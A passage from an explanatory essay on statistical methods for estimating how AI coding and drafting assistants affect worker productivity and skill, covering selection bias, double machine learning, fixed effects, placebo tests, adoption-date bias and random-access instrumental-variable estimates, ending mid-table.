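Being in the test group raised the purchase rate by 0.08 percentage points. Only 80% of the group saw the ad, so if the ad is the only reason for the difference, its effect on those who saw it is 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.1 points. Without the ad, 1.1% of them would have bought the product. Gordon and colleagues report the lift, which is the ratio of these two numbers, here 0.1 / 1.1, or 9%.

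Without the control group, an analyst would compare 1.2% with 0.6% and get a lift of 100%. Most of that gap comes from selection. People who spend more time online see more ads and also buy more online, and Facebook's auction favours users it predicts will do what the advertiser wants.

To remove the selection, Gordon and colleagues used over 5,000 features of each user and campaign. These included age, recent activity, stated interests, purchases over the previous month, and Facebook's own prediction of how likely the user was to respond. Their main method was double machine learning, which trains one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the treatment. For the average effect on people who saw the ad, the standard formula is

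τ̂ = (1/N₁) Σ [W − (1 − W) ê(X) / (1 − ê(X))] × (Y − μ̂₀(X))

where N₁ is the number of people who saw the ad, W is 1 for those people and 0 for the rest, and μ̂₀ predicts what someone would do without it. Each person who saw the ad contributes the difference between what they did and what the model predicts they would have done otherwise. People who did not see it contribute the model's errors, with the most weight on those who closely resemble the people who did. Subtracting these errors corrects the model's mistakes, much as in the DR-Learner, but the result is one average instead of an estimate for each kind of person.

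Both models were deep neural networks. Gordon and colleagues also tried a simpler method that compares people with similar propensity scores. The median lifts were:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity-score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

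Many experiments measured several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons in all. In 75% of them, the double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the experimental one. For final steps such as buying, half of the estimates were wrong by 57 percentage points or more.

Adjustment with double machine learning came closer to the experiment than the raw comparison did in about four cases out of five. But when the effect is small, an estimate can be far off even after adjustment removes most of the bias. Suppose that, in the invented campaign, adjustment raises the predicted purchase rate without the ad from 0.6% to 0.9%, when the true rate is 1.1%. This removes 60% of the bias, but the estimated lift is still 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%, almost four times the true lift. Estimates of deskilling could easily have the same problem, because colleagues often differ in ability by far more than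 a few months of AI use is likely to change it.

Gordon and colleagues believe the failure was more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook chooses an ad each time a slot opens, using fresh predictions and the bids of the advertisers competing at that moment. For most user features, the researchers had only the values from the Sunday before the campaign. They say that modeling the selection properly would require Facebook to log the information behind every auction, including whether the ad took part, whether it won, and whether the user then saw it.

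They could not test this explanation by repeating the analysis with auction-level data. But they cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who bid for ads through a purpose-built system, kept the details of each bid request, and recovered the experimental effect without using the control group. This supports their explanation, but it is one success on a much simpler system and doesn't show that better logging would work at Facebook.

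The errors were smaller in campaigns that sought new customers than in those that targeted people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also smaller when fewer people in the test group saw the ad, probably because this left more people who had not seen it for comparison. Even in these campaigns, average errors remained high.

### How closely accepting a suggestion resembles seeing an ad

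With both online ads and AI suggestions, the treatment depends on what is happening at a particular moment, while most recorded characteristics describe the person or the task more generally. Differences in activity can also bias estimates in both settings. A developer who writes more code sees more suggestions and has more chances to accept one, just as a heavy internet user sees more ads and has more chances to buy. Some coding assistants also use predictions of the user's response to decide what to show, as Facebook does with ads.

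Seeing an ad differs from accepting a suggestion mainly in who makes the final choice. An algorithm selects the ads, so a company could in principle keep its inputs. A person may accept a suggestion because it matches a plan in their head, which no log can fully capture. Chance also plays a larger part in whether a user sees an ad than in whether a developer accepts a suggestion already on the screen. Two identical users may differ in whether they saw an ad because one scrolled faster or because the advertiser's daily budget ran out. These accidents give the analyst comparable people with and without the treatment.

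In another respect, the advertising results may be too pessimistic a guide. An assistant that halves the time a task takes has a far larger effect than an ad that raises purchases by 5%, so the same amount of selection would distort the estimate less. This is a reason to trust logs more for large effects on assisted performance than for gradual changes in skill.

The direction of the error is less predictable for AI assistants than for advertising. Advertising estimates were usually too high, so an advertiser could discount them. Selection can make an AI assistant look better or worse than it is, as the examples of skill and workload showed, so an employer would not know whether to raise or lower the estimate.

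### When observational studies agree with trials

Medicine provides the strongest evidence that adjustment can work. The RCT-DUPLICATE project used American insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised drug trials. For each trial, the researchers applied the trial's rules on eligibility, treatments and outcomes to patients in the claims records. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the imitations' results and the trials' results.

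Their review covers 106 such pairs from 49 studies, including RCT-DUPLICATE:

| | All 106 pairs | 62 closest imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the trial results | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Pairs whose difference could be due to chance | 79% | 87% |

These figures are much better than the advertising results, although the last row depends partly on precision, because a small study with a wide margin of error can "agree" with almost any result. The correlation could be perfect even if every imitation overstated the effect by the same amount. But the effects in the imitations were, on average, close to those in the trials, so a large shared error is unlikely.

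A study counted as a close imitation of a trial only if its records measured the outcome adequately and it had a reasonable stand-in for the trial's comparison treatment. At least one of these two had to be good. The review also ruled out trials in which patients started treatment in hospital, stopped their usual medicine on entry, or had first shown that they could tolerate one of the treatments, as well as trials in which the treatment's effect was delayed.

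RCT-DUPLICATE also selected trials whose treatments, outcomes and entry rules researchers could measure in claims data, according to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*. The project's success shows what adjustment can do under favourable conditions, which are less common elsewhere.

A study of deskilling based on usage logs would fail at least two of them, because ordinary logs do not measure unaided performance and any loss of skill is likely to build up slowly. Comparing people who use an assistant with people who avoid it is also harder than most of the comparisons in these pairs. In 71% of the pairs, the trial compared two active treatments and the imitation used the same or similar ones. Doctors often have no strong reason to prefer one of two similar drugs, so the patients who get each may be much alike. The closest equivalent for AI would be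 comparing two assistants or two versions of one. People who use an assistant and people who avoid it probably differ much more. Wang and colleagues also excluded behavioural and educational interventions because they are hard to standardise, and learning to work with an AI assistant is more like those than like taking a pill.

Good average agreement between observational studies and trials may not help a firm that has only one log, because individual comparisons can vary widely. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combined 29 reviews and found that effects in observational studies were typically 0.92 times those in trials. However, it classed 43.2% of the individual differences as extreme. In 17.6% of comparisons, the two kinds of study found effects in opposite directions and the difference between them was statistically significant.

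Adjustment later worked even on some of LaLonde's data. In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba took the men whose earnings were known for two years before the training and compared them only with similar people from the national data. Their estimates came close to the experimental result for this group, a gain of $1,794. Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data and found that modern methods gave similar answers once the groups overlapped.

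But they also ran placebo tests, using earnings from before the training as the outcome. Training cannot change past earnings, so any estimated effect must come from bias. The tests generally did not support unconfoundedness. An analyst who tries five learners on a usage log and gets similar answers should not be too reassured, because all five assume there are no hidden confounders.

### Checking whether differences between people are real

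Estimating who benefits most is harder than estimating an average, even with experimental data. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, tried 17 methods on two randomised trials of aspirin after a stroke, with about 40,000 patients in total. They trained each method on two-thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest.

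One of their measures, the c-for-benefit, scores how well a method ranks patients by how much they gain from treatment. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. In their larger-scale results for the International Stroke Trial, an X-Learner built on random forests scored 0.890 on the patients used for training and 0.496 on the others. A T-Learner, also built on random forests, scored 0.972 and 0.491. All 17 methods scored between 0.491 and 0.524 on the patients not used for training.

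Another X-Learner, built on a Bayesian version of decision trees, did better on a measure of how well predicted effects match the effects observed in groups of patients, scoring 0.430 in training and 0.426 in testing. But its c-for-benefit on new patients was only 0.522, and Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was reliable. Training on one trial and testing on the other did not help.

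The methods may have missed real differences in how much patients benefit from aspirin, or the benefit may hardly vary with the characteristics the trials recorded. The trial data cannot show which is true, because nobody knows the true individual effects. Some methods can miss real differences even in a large sample. In simulations with 20,000 patients and real differences, causal forests did poorly, while logistic regression methods recovered the effects when their form matched the one used to generate the data.

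Either way, most of the methods produced a plausible-looking spread of benefits and harms and predicted patients' outcomes well. A firm with such results for its staff could easily start planning who should have the AI, but neither the spread nor the accurate predictions would show that the AI's effect really differed between staff members.

Wu and Yan (2026) report a more encouraging case in *Personalizing Marketplace Policies with Competing Objectives and Constrained Experiments*. Using data from an experiment that randomised clusters of jobs, they applied an X-Learner to decide how much free service a job marketplace should give each advertised job before asking the employer to pay. They then sorted new jobs into ten groups by predicted effect on payments, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the groups' predicted and observed effects. After launch, the policy delivered about 90% of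 the predicted gain.

Other learners ranked the jobs differently, however. A correlation of 1 below would mean identical rankings:

| Correlation with the X-Learner's ranking | Employer payments | Jobseeker engagement |
|---|---|---|
| R-Learner | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Causal forest | 0.35 | 0.78 |

All three learners used the same randomised data, so confounding cannot explain their disagreement. Wu and Yan suggest that the causal forest performed poorly because few employers paid, leaving too few payments in the small groups it compares. The same could happen in a usage log when the outcome is rare, such as a serious security flaw. A firm that picked the 10% of its staff who seemed to benefit most could then get very different lists from different learners.

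Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, offer a way to check such estimates. The analyst splits the experiment's data in two and uses one part to train any learner, which gives a predicted effect S(X) for each kind of person. The other part shows how well those predictions track the real effects, using the line

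τ(X) ≈ β₁ + β₂ (S(X) − E[S(X)])

Here β₁ is the average effect, and

β₂ = Cov[τ(X), S(X)] / Var[S(X)]

β₂ is 1 if the predictions are perfect, and 0 if they are pure noise or the effect is the same for everyone. Nobody observes τ(X), but random assignment lets the analyst estimate β₂ from differences between treated and untreated people.

Suppose a learner predicts that an AI assistant adds 2 points to the scores of half the staff and 10 points to those of the other half. In the held-out data, the gains are 5 and 7 points. Then β₂ = (7 − 5) / (10 − 2) = 0.25, so the difference between the groups is real, but the learner's prediction of it is four times too large. If both groups had gained 6 points, β₂ would be 0 and the firm would have no reason to treat them differently.

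To make the result easier to use, the analyst can sort people in the second part of the data by predicted effect and estimate the actual average effect in each group, as Wu and Yan did with their ten groups. The analyst can also compare the people who gain most with those who gain least, for instance on length of service. Because the answers depend on how the data are split, Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the process over many splits and report medians.

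They simulated 1,000 cases in which the treatment did nothing, and a random forest still produced effects that seemed to vary from person to person. Their check found no significant effect or variation, and using the fitted line instead of the forest's predictions cut the error by 68%. However, a β₂ near zero may only mean that the learner was poor, and detecting differences takes a larger sample than estimating an average.

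The check also requires random assignment with known probabilities, which is a bigger obstacle for usage logs. In the earlier example of two offices, hidden confounding produced estimates of −12 and zero, although the AI had no effect in either. If the firm checked these estimates against other workers from the same offices, it would get the same two numbers. The estimated β₂ would be exactly 1, so the check would appear to confirm a difference between the offices that does not exist.

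### An AI case without an experiment

In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) applied double machine learning to AI code review tools. They collected public pull requests from GitHub and had a language model judge whether developers acted on each tool's suggestions. They defined a tool's precision as the share of its suggestions that developers acted on, so acceptance is the outcome here and the tool that reviewed the code is the treatment.

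Teams choose their own tools, so a tool may score well because it works in projects where developers readily act on suggestions. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for nine characteristics, including the size of the change and the programming language. For five of the 12 tools they compared, the differences in precision from all other tools were:

| Tool | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
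| Cubic | +15.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Devin | +11.5 points | +4.6 points |
| Codex | +4.6 points | +0.5 points |
| Copilot | −1.5 points | +1.2 points |
| CodeRabbit | −7.4 points | −3.0 points |

The paper reports a correlation of 0.86 between the rankings before and after adjustment, although its published estimates for the 12 tools give about 0.96. It presents the similar rankings as evidence that selection does not drive the results, while acknowledging that unobserved confounders probably remain. That conclusion is too strong, because the rankings could also be similar if the nine characteristics captured little of the bias. The advertising study adjusted for thousands of features and still had large errors.

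Some of the nine characteristics are also poor choices for adjustment. Four count human reviewers, human comments, rounds of discussion and code changes after the tool's review, and a fifth counts the tool's own suggestions. Later code changes can result from the tool's suggestions, so adjusting for them may remove part of the tool's effect. Adjustment reduces Devin's advantage from 11.5 points to 4.6, but it is impossible to know how much of that drop comes from removing bias rather than part of the real effect.

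The main analysis also excludes pull requests with no human activity after the review, which make up more than half of the total. This removes cases where nobody looked at the suggestions, but it may also introduce selection bias, because a tool can influence whether people respond.

As a partial check, Zhang and colleagues ran the tools on the same 50 pull requests and compared the tools' suggestions with a list of problems compiled by experts. Across 11 tools, the ranking by precision on this test had a correlation of 0.69 with the ranking from developers' behaviour. Differences between projects cannot explain the expert-based ranking, because every tool reviewed the same code. But the comparison used the unadjusted behaviour scores, so it does not show whether the adjustment made them more accurate. To find out, they would need an experiment that assigned tools to pull requests at random.

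With data from Alibaba's trial at Taobao, an analyst could test whether statistical adjustment recovers the experimental effect of an AI assistant. The analyst would set aside the workers who did not have the assistant, use the other workers' logs to estimate the effect of using its drafts, and compare that estimate with the experimental result. The same test for deskilling would also have required Alibaba to measure how both groups performed without the assistant at the end of the trial.

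## Comparing the same person over time

Much of the selection bias in usage logs comes from comparing different people. If a log covers many weeks, an analyst can instead compare each person's weeks of heavy AI use with their weeks of little or no use. Skill that stays constant affects both equally, so it cancels out even if nobody has measured it.

### Person and week fixed effects

The usual method is a regression with fixed effects. A person fixed effect is a separate constant for each person, and it captures everything about them that doesn't change during the study. A week fixed effect does the same for each week, and captures anything that affects everyone at once. Suppose two engineers submit these numbers of pull requests:

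| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong engineer | 6, without AI | 9, with AI | +3 |
| Weaker engineer | 2, without AI | 4, without AI | +2 |

Comparing the two engineers in week 2 gives a difference of 5, most of which is due to skill. The strong engineer's output rose by 3, but the weaker engineer also submitted 2 more without AI, perhaps because the company had a release that week. Subtracting the weaker engineer's change from the strong engineer's leaves 3 − 2 = 1. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both engineers' output would have changed by the same amount without the AI.

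That assumption fails if the strong engineer also had an easier task in week 2. The extra pull request might then have nothing to do with AI, and neither kind of fixed effect would help:

| Confounder | Person fixed effect | Week fixed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stable skill | Removes it | Leaves it |
| Company-wide deadline or holiday | Leaves it | Removes it |
| An easy task or a good week for one person | Leaves it | Leaves it |
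| Skill that changes during the study | Leaves it | Removes only changes that everyone shares |

### Forty-three weeks at Microsoft

Heilman and colleagues used this approach on their 16,223 Microsoft engineers, with data from February to December 2025. They counted each engineer's weekly interactions with Copilot, meaning suggestions, prompts and acceptances. About a third of the weeks had none. They divided the rest into three roughly equal groups: low use (1 to 41 interactions), moderate (42 to 164) and high (165 or more). The outcome was the number of pull requests that an engineer created that week and completed within 28 days. Their regression was

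ln E[PRs_it] = β₁Coding_it + β₂Browser_it + β₃Low_it + β₄Moderate_it + β₅High_it + α_i + δ_t

where i is the engineer, t is the week, α_i is the person fixed effect and δ_t is the week fixed effect. Coding and Browser are hours of active use of code editors and web browsers. Low, Moderate and High equal 1 in weeks with that level of use and 0 otherwise, so the comparison is always with weeks of no use.

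Because the left side is a logarithm, the coefficients can be converted to percentages. The estimate of β₅ was 0.340, and e^0.340 is 1.405, so engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in high-use weeks than in zero-use weeks with the same coding and browser time. The increases for low and moderate use were 21.0% and 39.4%.

The way the study measures use could inflate these figures. Copilot probably shows more suggestions to someone typing new code than to someone debugging, even if both spend the same time in the editor. High-use weeks may therefore be weeks of writing new code, which plausibly produces more pull requests even without AI. Other AI use could lower the estimate, because the data exclude Copilot's command-line version and some zero-use weeks may have involved it or other AI tools.

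### Why coding time changes the question

Heilman and colleagues controlled for coding time because engineers do more of everything in busy weeks. But Copilot may also reduce the time a task takes, which would make coding time partly a mediator. Holding it fixed gives an estimate of how many more pull requests engineers complete in the same number of hours because of Copilot, which the researchers call an efficiency effect, rather than Copilot's total effect on the number of pull requests completed.

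Suppose an engineer completes 4 pull requests in 20 hours of coding without AI. With Copilot, the same 4 take 15 hours, and the engineer spends the other 5 in meetings. The total effect on pull requests is zero. But in 15 hours without AI, the engineer would have completed only 3, so the efficiency effect is a gain of one-third. If the engineer instead spent the other 5 hours coding at the new pace, the total effect would also be a gain of one-third.

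Heilman and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound on the total effect because it excludes time savings. They assume that engineers do not systematically move the saved time to other work. If engineers do, the total effect can be smaller than the efficiency effect. In the regression, each extra hour of coding is associated with 2.2% more pull requests. Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that a heavy user who also coded for 5 fewer hours would complete about 26% more pull requests, instead of 40.5% more.

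### What the placebo tests can exclude

Placebo tests, like those Imbens and Xu ran on earnings from before the job training, rerun the analysis with a treatment or outcome that should show no effect. Heilman and colleagues ran two of them and five other checks:

| Check | Result | Explanation it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo treatment: AI use in Word, Teams and other office software | Close to zero, at most about +3% | Weeks of general enthusiasm for AI |
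| Placebo outcome: teammates' pull requests | About +1–2% | Team deadlines |
| Timing: Copilot use in the previous or following week | Near zero or slightly negative | Productive spells lasting several weeks |
| Task mix: reviews of colleagues' code | Rise with Copilot use | Less reviewing and more writing |
| Size: pull requests touching seven or more files | +70% in high-use weeks | Splitting the same work into smaller pieces |
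| Type: excluding changes only to configuration files or documentation | +58% in high-use weeks | A shift towards those easier changes |
| Days of use instead of interactions | +54% in weeks with four or more days of use | A result that depends on one measure of use |

A week with an easy coding task could pass almost all of these checks. The task might raise an engineer's Copilot use and pull requests that week without affecting their use of AI in Word, their teammates' output or the weeks before and after. The size and type checks would also miss it, because even a large change can be easy if it applies a familiar edit across many source files.

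The increase in reviews counts against the idea that engineers were simply reviewing less, but its cause is unclear. Copilot in a code editor has no obvious direct role in reviewing a colleague's work, so engineers might use Copilot more and review more in weeks when they are energetic. Copilot could also have freed up time for reviews, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that easier tasks and bursts of motivation could still distort the estimate, since file counts and coding time don't fully capture them. The checks make some gain more believable, but they don't justify treating 40.5% as the effect of the tool.

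Bursts of activity can also be much shorter than a week. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, studied Google searches in the half hour after people got an answer from an AI chatbot. People often consult a chatbot in the middle of something, such as planning a trip, and would have made many of the later searches anyway. To measure this, Iannelli and Ai added "inert" timestamps to the same people's records, at moments when their recent browsing looked similar but no chatbot answer occurred. Let R be the search rate after real answers, P the rate after inert timestamps and Q the rate at ordinary moments. The share of the apparent effect that appears without any answer is

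(P − Q) / (R − Q)

This share was 76% for answers that followed recent browsing. When Iannelli and Ai compared each answer only with moments of similar recent activity, the apparent increase fell from 2.87 to 0.79 searches an hour.

Iannelli and Ai also tested whether placebo tests would reveal a bad comparison. They simulated data in which the chatbot had no effect, but the timing of questions depended on details of recent activity that the matching ignored. Matching still showed an increase in searches, and a realistically sized placebo test could not distinguish this case from one where matching worked. So a biased analysis can pass a placebo test because the test is too imprecise or because it checks for the wrong confounder. The Microsoft study has 413,732 engineer-weeks of data, so the second problem is the greater worry there.

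### Before and after adoption

Other studies compare work before and after people start using a tool. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied engineers at Microsoft who used Claude Code or Copilot CLI in the week of 5–11 January 2026, when use of these agents was starting to grow quickly there. They used a synthetic control, which predicts a treated group's output without the treatment from untreated groups whose output moved with it in the past. They randomly divided a sample of engineers who never used either tool into ten groups. Using 461 days of earlier data, they trained a model to predict the adopters' daily merged pull requests from those of the ten groups, then used it to predict what the adopters would have merged over the next 115 days without the agents. The adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

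As a placebo test, they pretended the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. The estimate was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%, so adopters were not clearly pulling ahead in the autumn. But the test cannot detect a confounder that appeared in January, such as a new project that led engineers to try an agent and also required many pull requests.

The choice of comparison group might also inflate the result. Engineers who ran out of coding work in the spring had less reason to try an agent, so they were more likely to stay in the group that never used one. Their falling output would lower the output predicted for adopters and make the agents look better. The October test would not detect this either, because it ends before the spring.

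Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared different weeks for the same adopter, using person and week fixed effects but no control for coding time. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50.1% more when they used one on five or more days. Attendance probably explains part of the 50.1% figure, since an engineer who is away for half the week can't use an agent on five days or submit much code.

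Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) applied difference-in-differences to open-source Java projects in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*. They dated adoption by the first visible trace of an AI agent, such as a configuration file or a commit (a saved code change) that named an AI as co-author. They followed 74 adopting projects and 77 similar ones for 13 months each. Because projects adopted in different months, the researchers used an imputation estimator. This method estimates project and month effects from data without adoption, predicts what each adopter's later months would have looked like without it, and subtracts the prediction from the actual result.

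The main outcome, structural flaws per thousand lines of code, fell by 6.7%. But the number of flaws barely changed (+1.1%, not statistically significant), while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. A firm that judged skill by errors per thousand lines could be misled in the same way, because an AI that writes longer code would make its users look more careful even if they made just as many errors.

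Adopters and controls followed similar trends before adoption, and a placebo date three months early showed no effect. But some of the 12.8% growth may still come from how the study dated adoption. A busy month is more likely to contain a project's first AI-co-authored commit, and the code from that month stays in the project afterwards.

### How an adoption date can create an effect

A dispute over scientists' use of AI concerned this problem. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported that scientists who adopted AI produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. Its event study, which tracks output around an adoption date, used a detector to flag abstracts that an AI had probably helped write, and dated each scientist's adoption to the first month with a flagged abstract.

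Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this rule can produce an apparent gain even if AI has no effect. They call the cause stopping-time selection because the search for an adoption date stops at the first flag.

Suppose a scientist posts an average of one paper a month, and the detector flags each paper at random with probability 0.2. In a month with n papers, the chance of at least one flag is

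1 − 0.8ⁿ

This is 20% for one paper and 49% for three, so the first flag tends to come in a busy month. The month before it cannot contain a flagged paper, or adoption would have an earlier date. Months with few papers are the most likely to escape a flag, so the month before adoption tends to be quiet. No such condition applies to later months. If monthly output follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, the averages are:

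| Month | Papers |
|---|---|
| Before the first flag | 0.8 |
| Of the first flag | 1.9 |
| Any month after the first flag | 1.0 |

An event study that uses the month before adoption as its baseline estimates a lasting gain of 1.0 / 0.8 − 1 = 25%, even though the scientist's underlying productivity never changed. In general, if the chance of a flag is p and average output is μ, the baseline month averages μ(1 − p) and later months average μ. Checking the trend before adoption may not reveal this bias. In this example, the trend looks flat because every month between the start of detection and the first flag averages 0.8.

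Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 scientists whose output AI did not affect. When they dated adoption by the first flag, standard tests showed a significant gain 99.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% when they chose adoption dates at random. They then reconstructed the original analysis from real papers and got an average gain of about 43%. When they replaced the AI detector with a search for the ordinary words "data", "paper" or "find", the gain was about 45%.

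Kusumegi and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the bias is real but explains only part of their result. They argue that the placebos can also reflect a real gain, because scientists who write more papers are more likely to be flagged under any rule. When they assigned random flags as often as the detector did, the detector still gave an estimate about 13% higher. They also identified adopters from papers posted in 2023, then compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output was 17.3% higher, while the same procedure on pre-ChatGPT data gave −0.9%.

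The reply makes a good case that the dating rule did not create the whole association, but the remaining estimates are much smaller than the reconstructed 43%. The comparison of 2024 with 2022 also has no control group, and scientists may have started using AI just as their output was about to grow for other reasons. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that any of their estimates is causal.

A firm would introduce the same bias by dating adoption to a worker's first accepted suggestion. The first acceptance is most likely to fall in a week with many suggestions, and no earlier week has one. Microsoft's synthetic control is less exposed to this bias because its baseline is 461 days of work instead of a short period selected for having no AI use.

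The adoption date can also come from an event that individual workers do not control. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa et al., 2025) used the June 2021 technical preview of GitHub Copilot, which officially supported only some programming languages. It compared contributors to Microsoft-owned open-source projects in supported languages with contributors in other languages, before and after the preview. Because the preview set the adoption date, a busy month for a contributor could not change it. However, this method estimates the effect of working in a supported language, not of using Copilot, and anything else that affected those languages differently after June 2021 would bias the estimate.

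### Why these designs are weaker for skill loss

All these studies measure the output of people or projects with AI available, and output can fall without any loss of skill. Xu and colleagues found that after Copilot arrived, experienced core contributors made 19% fewer commits but reviewed 6.5% more code. The researchers attribute the drop in commits to less experienced contributors submitting more code that needed checking and rework, which left core contributors less time to write their own.

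Ordinary fixed effects would be unsuitable even with a good measure of unaided performance. Imai and Kim (2019), in *When Should We Use Unit Fixed Effects Regression Models for Causal Inference*, show that they assume that past treatment does not directly affect current outcomes and that past outcomes do not affect current treatment. Deskilling is by definition an effect of past AI use on current performance, so it violates the first assumption. The second also fails if people who have lost skill then rely more on the AI.

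Suppose everyone at a firm starts out completing 10 tasks a week without AI and 13 with it. They use it in alternate weeks, half the staff in odd weeks and half in even weeks. Each week of use permanently lowers a worker's output by 0.2 tasks a week, with or without the AI. After 40 weeks, everyone has used it for 20 weeks and lost 4 tasks a week:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 13 |
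| After 40 weeks | 6 | 9 |

If output would otherwise have stayed at 10, these workers now do worse with the AI than if they had never used it. But a regression with person and week fixed effects estimates that the AI adds about 3 tasks a week. Because the decline is nearly the same for everyone, the week fixed effects absorb it as if it were a company-wide slump. The AI even seems to become more useful in percentage terms, because its advantage grows from 30% to 50%.

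When use comes in streaks, the estimate mixes present and past effects. Suppose using AI this week changes output by β₀ and having used it last week changes it by β₁. *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects* (2020) shows that, if output is otherwise stable, a regression with person fixed effects converges on

β₀ + β₁ρ

where ρ measures how closely one week's use follows the previous week's, relative to each person's average. With β₀ = 3, β₁ = −1 and ρ = 0.5, the estimate is 2.5. Yet the immediate gain is 3, and someone who uses the AI every week gains only 2. This bias can arise even if the firm assigns the AI at random, as long as it does so in streaks.

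*A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) suggests handling lingering effects by counting a few periods after the treatment ends as treated. That may be sensible for estimating an immediate effect, but the most useful weeks for studying deskilling are those when people work without AI after having used it, and this method would count those weeks as treated.

An analyst could add past use to the regression. Heilman and colleagues did this in their timing check with the previous week's use, but a one-week lag is too short to detect a gradual loss of skill. If 43 weeks of heavy use lowered output by 10%, each week would account for only about 0.2%. Their main usage estimates have standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points, which are too large to detect an effect that small. Their near-zero result for the previous week's use is therefore not evidence that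 skill was stable.

Skill can also grow during a study. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found an especially large gain from agents among engineers in their first year at Microsoft, but warn that these engineers may still have been learning the job. The researchers had already excluded anyone with less than six months' service for this reason. If newcomers use an agent more as they settle in, a person fixed effect cannot separate the agent's contribution from that of learning the job. This learning could also hide a loss of skill.

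The right comparison for deskilling is Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect, which can't be estimated from a worker's own past. The worker had less experience in the weeks before they first used the AI, and by the later weeks without it, the AI may already have changed their skill. A longer log adds more of these later weeks but still doesn't show how the worker would perform today if they had never used the AI.

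## Random access as a way to isolate the effect of use

A firm can remove selection by giving access to the AI at random. It can't make people use the tool, but it can still estimate the effect of use on those who do.

Suppose a firm gives an assistant to 500 of its 1,000 workers, chosen at random. Of these, 300 use it, and nobody in the other half can. The firm then scores everyone's work:

| | Workers | Mean score |
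|---|---|---|
| No access | 500 | 70 |
| Access | 500 | 73 |
| Access, used the AI | 300 | 71 |
| Access, did not use it | 200 | 76 |

The intention-to-treat (ITT) effect is the effect of being given access, whether or not people use it. Here it is 73 − 70 = 3 points. Random assignment gives both halves about the same mix of skill, so selection can't explain the gap. An analyst with only the usage log would compare users with non-users and get 71 − 76 = −5.

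To get from access to use, assume that access does nothing for the 200 people who ignore the tool. They would then have scored 76 without it too, and the half without access should contain about 200 people like them. The other 300 in that half must average

(500 × 70 − 200 × 76) / 300 = 66

These 300 are the counterparts of the users, so use raised the users' scores from 66 to 71. Dividing the ITT by the share who used the tool gives the same answer:

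3 / 0.6 = 5

This is the local average treatment effect, or LATE. The advertising study used the same division to get from being in the test group to seeing the ad. In general, let Z be 1 for people with access and 0 for the rest, and let W be 1 for people who use the AI:

LATE = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[W | Z = 1] − E[W | Z = 0])

If 10% of the people without access had found a way to use the tool, the firm would divide by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and get 6. The effect is "local" because it applies only to what economists call compliers, people who use the AI if they have access and not otherwise. The experiment doesn't show how much the 200 workers who ignored the tool would have gained or lost by using it.

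### The assumptions behind the division

Economists call Z an instrument, meaning something that changes the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Random assignment alone does not guarantee that Z meets this definition.

The relevance condition requires that access to AI suggestions changes how much people use them, which an analyst can check in the log. A small change makes the estimated effect of use imprecise. If access raises use by only 5 percentage points, dividing the ITT estimate by 0.05 multiplies it and its random error by 20.

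Exclusion requires access to affect performance only through use. This can fail if, for example, workers borrow ideas from drafts they don't send, or if access comes with training or a manager who expects more. Suppose an introductory course adds 1 point to the score of everyone with access. Then only 2 of the 3 points come from use, and the true effect is 2 / 0.6, or about 3.3 points instead of 5. If the suggestions instead distract everyone with access and lower their scores by 1 point, use must have added 4 points to the group average, and the true effect is about 6.7 points.

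The third assumption, monotonicity, rules out defiers, who use AI only if they don't get access. There can't be any if the firm controls the only tool, but there can be if "use" includes public chatbots. Someone who has been using a chatbot privately might give up AI once the firm introduces an official tool and bans the others. Suppose half the staff are compliers who gain 4 points from AI, and a tenth are defiers who gain 10. The ITT is 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the difference in use is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.5, which is smaller than the effect on either group.

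### Four weeks at Alibaba

Ni and colleagues applied this method to the drafting assistant at Taobao. They randomly gave it to 2,895 new workers, while 3,045 continued with the standard tools. During the four-week experiment, the two groups handled 2.56 million chats and received about 390,000 ratings. To make the estimates more precise, the researchers compared each worker's change since the previous four weeks with the change in the control group.

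On an average day, workers with the assistant used its draft in 28.7% of their chats. In the regressions, access raised use by 25.4 percentage points, or by 22.8 points on days with customer ratings, so the LATEs are about four times the ITTs:

| Outcome | Access (ITT) | Use (LATE) |
|---|---|---|
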